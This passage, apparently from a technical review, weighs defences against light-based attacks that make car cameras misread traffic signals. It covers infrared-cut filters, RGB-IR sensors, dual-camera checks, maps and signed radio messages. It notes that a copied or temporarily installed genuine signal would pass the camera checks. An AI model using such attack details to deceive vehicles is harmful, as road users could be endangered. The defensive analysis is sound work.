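| Infrared traffic light (Wang and colleagues) | 20 W of LEDs | 2,000 W |
| Infrared torch and printed film (Zimmer and colleagues) | 12 W | 1,200 W |
| Laser on a sign, outdoors (Sato and colleagues) | 0.045–0.226 W | 4.5–22.6 W |

The laser's power would then be far above 0.5 watts, the threshold for the most dangerous safety class. An attacker with a lamp could make up part of the loss by narrowing the beam. Concentrating the light twentyfold would cut the power needed from 2,000 watts to 100, but the lamp would then work only on cameras within the beam.

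A filter has to be in the camera to work well. Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering a sign with infrared-absorbing film, but found that the film made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

### The price of a filter

Wang and colleagues argued that a filter costing $100 to $150 would add 10 to 15 per cent to the price of a camera costing about $1,000. They cite a shop page for a depth-camera starter kit and an optics supplier's catalogue for these prices, neither of which gives the price of car parts bought in bulk.

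Industry totals suggest much lower prices. Yole Group's *Automotive Imaging Market Surges Toward $8.7B Milestone* (2025) puts revenue from car camera modules at almost $6 billion in 2024. Its *Camera modules reimagined* reports that more than 250 million modules were shipped for vehicles that year, which works out to about $24 per module. That average includes simple parking cameras, and forward-facing cameras cost more, but $1,000 is about forty times the average.

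The price of a filter is harder to estimate. MarketPublishers' *Global Camera Ir Cut Filters (Ircf) Market Research Report 2025* (2025) values the market for camera filters at $325.8 million in 2024, when manufacturers shipped about 7 billion camera modules. That comes to roughly 5 cents per module. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for a car's filter, because about 96 per cent of the modules went into phones and other consumer products, and a filter for a car has to survive more heat and vibration.

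A carmaker building 500,000 cars a year with eight cameras each would spend $400 million to $600 million a year on filters at $100 to $150 each. At $1 each, twenty times the average above, it would spend $4 million. Price is therefore a weak argument against fitting filters to new cars. Kühr and colleagues accept that replacing cameras in cars already on the road may not be feasible, so software checks are most useful for those cars.

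### The effect on night vision

The objection that a filter weakens night vision has a sounder physical basis. Zimmer and colleagues add that infrared helps cameras find lane markings. But neither they nor Wang and colleagues measured how much a filter worsens a camera's detection at night, and Kühr and colleagues mention the problem without testing it.

The loss depends heavily on the lamps that light the scene. The table shows how much signal a clear pixel keeps behind a filter that blocks all light beyond 700 nanometres. The pixel's sensitivity peaks near 600 nanometres, falls to half at 800 and almost disappears at 1,000. The light an object receives from headlamps falls with the square of its distance, and the last column uses this to give the distance at which an object produces the same pixel value with the filter as it did at 100 metres without it.

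| Headlamp | Signal left with the filter | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Filament bulb at 2,800 K | 41% | 64 m |
| White LED | 97% | 98 m |

Losing a third of this distance is a serious drawback for a car with halogen headlamps. With LED headlamps, the filter removes almost none of the car's own light, because the lamps emit hardly any infrared, though it would still remove some light from older street lamps and other cars' halogen lamps. The figures in the table cover only brightness. Some dark clothing reflects infrared much better than visible light, so a pedestrian could lose more contrast than these figures suggest.

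Wang and colleagues also claim that a filter would make the camera's colours inaccurate, but the opposite seems to be true. The two papers they cite concern sensors that record colour and infrared together, and Sato and colleagues explain that ordinary cameras have filters so that they reproduce colour accurately. Wang and colleagues suggest using lidar, at around $5,000, to make up for the night vision a camera loses with a filter, but this would cost far more than the filter.

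Despite these objections, Sato and colleagues concede that a filter is more robust than their own laser-speckle detector and needs no complex machine learning. They recommend that carmakers use either filters or an adequate defence such as their detector.

### Which production cameras admit infrared

There is little public information about current cars. Zimmer and colleagues do not say which Mobileye or Mercedes cameras let infrared through. They cite two patents, from 2011 and 2018, and name one camera module sold without a filter, e-con Systems' STURDeCAM88. A patent shows that a company considered a design, and a module on sale may never have gone into a production car. The researchers reported their attack to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi, but their paper describes no replies.

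Tesla may have changed its practice. A table in Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* lists the lens coating as "Standard" for the company's older cameras and "Deep Red IR Cut / Anti-Glare" for the newer ones. If this is right, the infrared lamp that deceived a Model 3 in 2021 would appear much weaker in a newer car's camera images. But the table gives no source for the coating information and no wavelength at which the coating starts to block light. It also lists the newer sensor as an estimated Sony IMX490, while the article's text calls it an IMX963.

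The type of colour filter array also doesn't show whether a camera blocks infrared. Yole Group reports that RCCB and RCCC arrays are replacing the usual RGGB in cars, but a carmaker can put an infrared-cut filter in front of any of them. The simplest test is to point an infrared lamp of known power at a parked car's camera and examine the recorded video. Someone could test each current model this way in an afternoon, if the car lets its owner save the video.

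### Recording infrared separately

RGB-IR sensors have a fourth kind of pixel that responds only to infrared. Software can subtract its reading from the red, green and blue values to recover the visible colour, and keep the infrared image for finding pedestrians and lane markings. Yole Group expects these sensors to be used in driver-monitoring cameras but does not mention them in forward-facing ones. No one appears to have tested an RGB-IR sensor against false lights.

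The sensitivities assumed for the colour test show what such a sensor could do. In this example, the infrared pixel responds to infrared in the same way as the blue pixel, and the values for the filament lamp are scaled so that red is 100 units.

| Lamp | Red | Green | Blue | Infrared pixel | Red left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red LED, 630 nm | 80 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 80 (100%) |
| Filament tail lamp | 100 | 56 | 50 | 48 | 52 (52%) |
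| Infrared lamp, 780 nm | 47 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 20 (43%) |
| Infrared lamp, 850 nm | 75 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 5 (7%) |

The subtraction almost erases the infrared lamp at 850 nanometres, while a genuine filament lamp still looks red. It does not solve the problem at 780 nanometres, where the red filter passes much more light than the infrared pixel records, so the remaining red value is close to that of the filament lamp.

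A filter that passes visible light and one narrow infrared band would block the 780-nanometre lamp, but it would also lose most of the benefit at night. Under a filament lamp, a band 50 nanometres wide around 850 nanometres would recover only about a fifth of the light that a full filter removes. The car would need an infrared headlamp to make good use of the band.

Sensors that block infrared only by day are less suitable. Zimmer and colleagues point to a new design that works like an infrared-cut filter in daylight but stays sensitive to infrared in the dark. It would protect the camera by day, when sunlight already makes infrared attacks difficult, and leave it exposed at night.

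A car with two forward cameras could have an infrared-blocking filter on one of them. Software would compare each lamp's brightness in the two images, repeating the experiment by Kühr and colleagues on every pair. On the assumed sensor, a red LED would keep nearly all its red value behind the filter, a filament tail lamp about 30 per cent, and an infrared lamp 1 per cent. These values are much easier to separate than those in the table above. The unfiltered camera would preserve night vision, and the car could detect infrared aimed at it, which filters on both cameras would hide. The comparison requires unsaturated pixels, and a very narrow beam might reach only one lens. This arrangement is inferred from the physics and still needs a trial.

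### A visible lamp that passes both checks

Kühr and colleagues also built a version of their spinning display that uses visible light, which an infrared-cut filter would not block. In front of a stop sign, blue, cyan and magenta circles caused a misreading in every image, at every brightness and at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. Red circles did so in every image at 20 metres but in none at 5. People can see the display when its LEDs are on, but it looks almost transparent when they are off.

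A copy of a traffic signal is harder to detect than any of these displays. If someone buys a standard red LED signal and hangs it above a road, it lights the asphalt and has the colour of a genuine signal, so it passes both checks. Each result is as likely for the copy as for a genuine signal, so both checks have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Even with better cameras, the checks could not detect a genuine signal installed without permission. They test whether a lamp behaves physically as a genuine one would, and a prankster could put up the same model of temporary signal that a road authority uses at roadworks. Both signals would emit the same light. The checks would also miss a genuine signal whose controller someone has tampered with, for the same reason.

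A human driver would probably stop for a convincing copy too, so the car cannot rely on the driver to notice it.

### Position, maps and other cameras

The position of a signal can reveal a crude copy, but a single image would give the car little reason to reject the infrared model that deceived the Tesla. The model was about 31 centimetres tall, while a full-size housing for three 300-millimetre lamps is about 105, so the model at 10 metres looks as tall as a real signal at 34 metres. Their angles above the horizon are also close. The car accepted the model only when it hung at least 2.45 metres up. From a camera 1.3 metres above the road, a lamp at that height and 10 metres away appears 6.6 degrees above the horizon, and a real signal 5 metres up and 34 metres away appears at 6.2 degrees.

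Movement separates them. If the car drives 5 metres closer, the model doubles in size in the image, while the real signal grows by only 17 per cent. Software that knows how far the car has travelled can calculate the original distance from the growth:

d = m · s₂ / (s₂ − s₁)

where m is the distance travelled and s₁ and s₂ are the lamp's sizes before and after. For the model, this gives 5 × 2 / (2 − 1) = 10 metres. Two cameras can do the same without any movement. With a view of 50 degrees across 1,280 pixels and lenses 10 centimetres apart, the lamp's position differs between the images by about 14 pixels at 10 metres and 4 at 34. A full-size copy at the normal height passes all these tests.

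More cameras help little against such a copy, because it looks genuine to each of them. They can reveal a contradiction in the scene, such as a second signal for the same lane that shows green, but a careful attacker would choose a road without a second signal.

Zimmer and colleagues discuss only maps among these further sources of evidence, and they doubt that maps are of much value. They note that map data is often missing or outdated for new roads, indoor sites and roadworks. They also expect that a car will probably brake if it reads a limit of 20 km/h where its map gives 80. They did not test this, but if they are right, an attacker who only wants to slow the car down may succeed even when the map is correct.

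Maps also don't show a signal's current colour. If a copy hangs at a junction with real signals, a map could show that there is an extra signal, provided it records every lamp and its exact position.

### Signed messages from the signal

Some junctions broadcast the state of their signals by radio. The junction's equipment can add to each message a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The car checks the signature against a certificate from a trusted organisation. The message must also include a time and a place, or an attacker could record it and replay it later or elsewhere. Unlike the two light checks, a valid signature is evidence that the sender has the right to run a signal, because the organisation can refuse to certify anyone who doesn't.

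A missing message is stronger evidence of a false signal when more genuine signals broadcast. A false signal has no certified equipment, so the car never receives a valid message from it. If 10 per cent of genuine signals broadcast, a missing message has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.90 = 1.1 and is very weak evidence that the signal is false. If 95 per cent do, the ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20. An attacker could also jam the radio near a genuine signal, so a car should not ignore a red light solely because it receives no message.

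A message that contradicts the camera is stronger evidence. Suppose a false red lamp hangs beside a genuine signal that is green half the time. The signed message will contradict the false lamp in 50 per cent of cases. With genuine lamps, a contradiction might arise in 0.1 per cent of cases, because the car has matched the message to the wrong lane or received it late. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.001 = 500, which is easily enough to justify warning the driver. The earlier example required a ratio of 1,000,000 for ignoring a red light, and to reach that, such mistakes would have to occur at most once in two million genuine signals.

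These rates are invented, and no one appears to have tested signed messages against a false light. Signing also doesn't help if an attacker controls the junction's equipment, which would then sign false messages. Coverage is likely to be poorest for portable signals at roadworks, which are also most often missing from maps.
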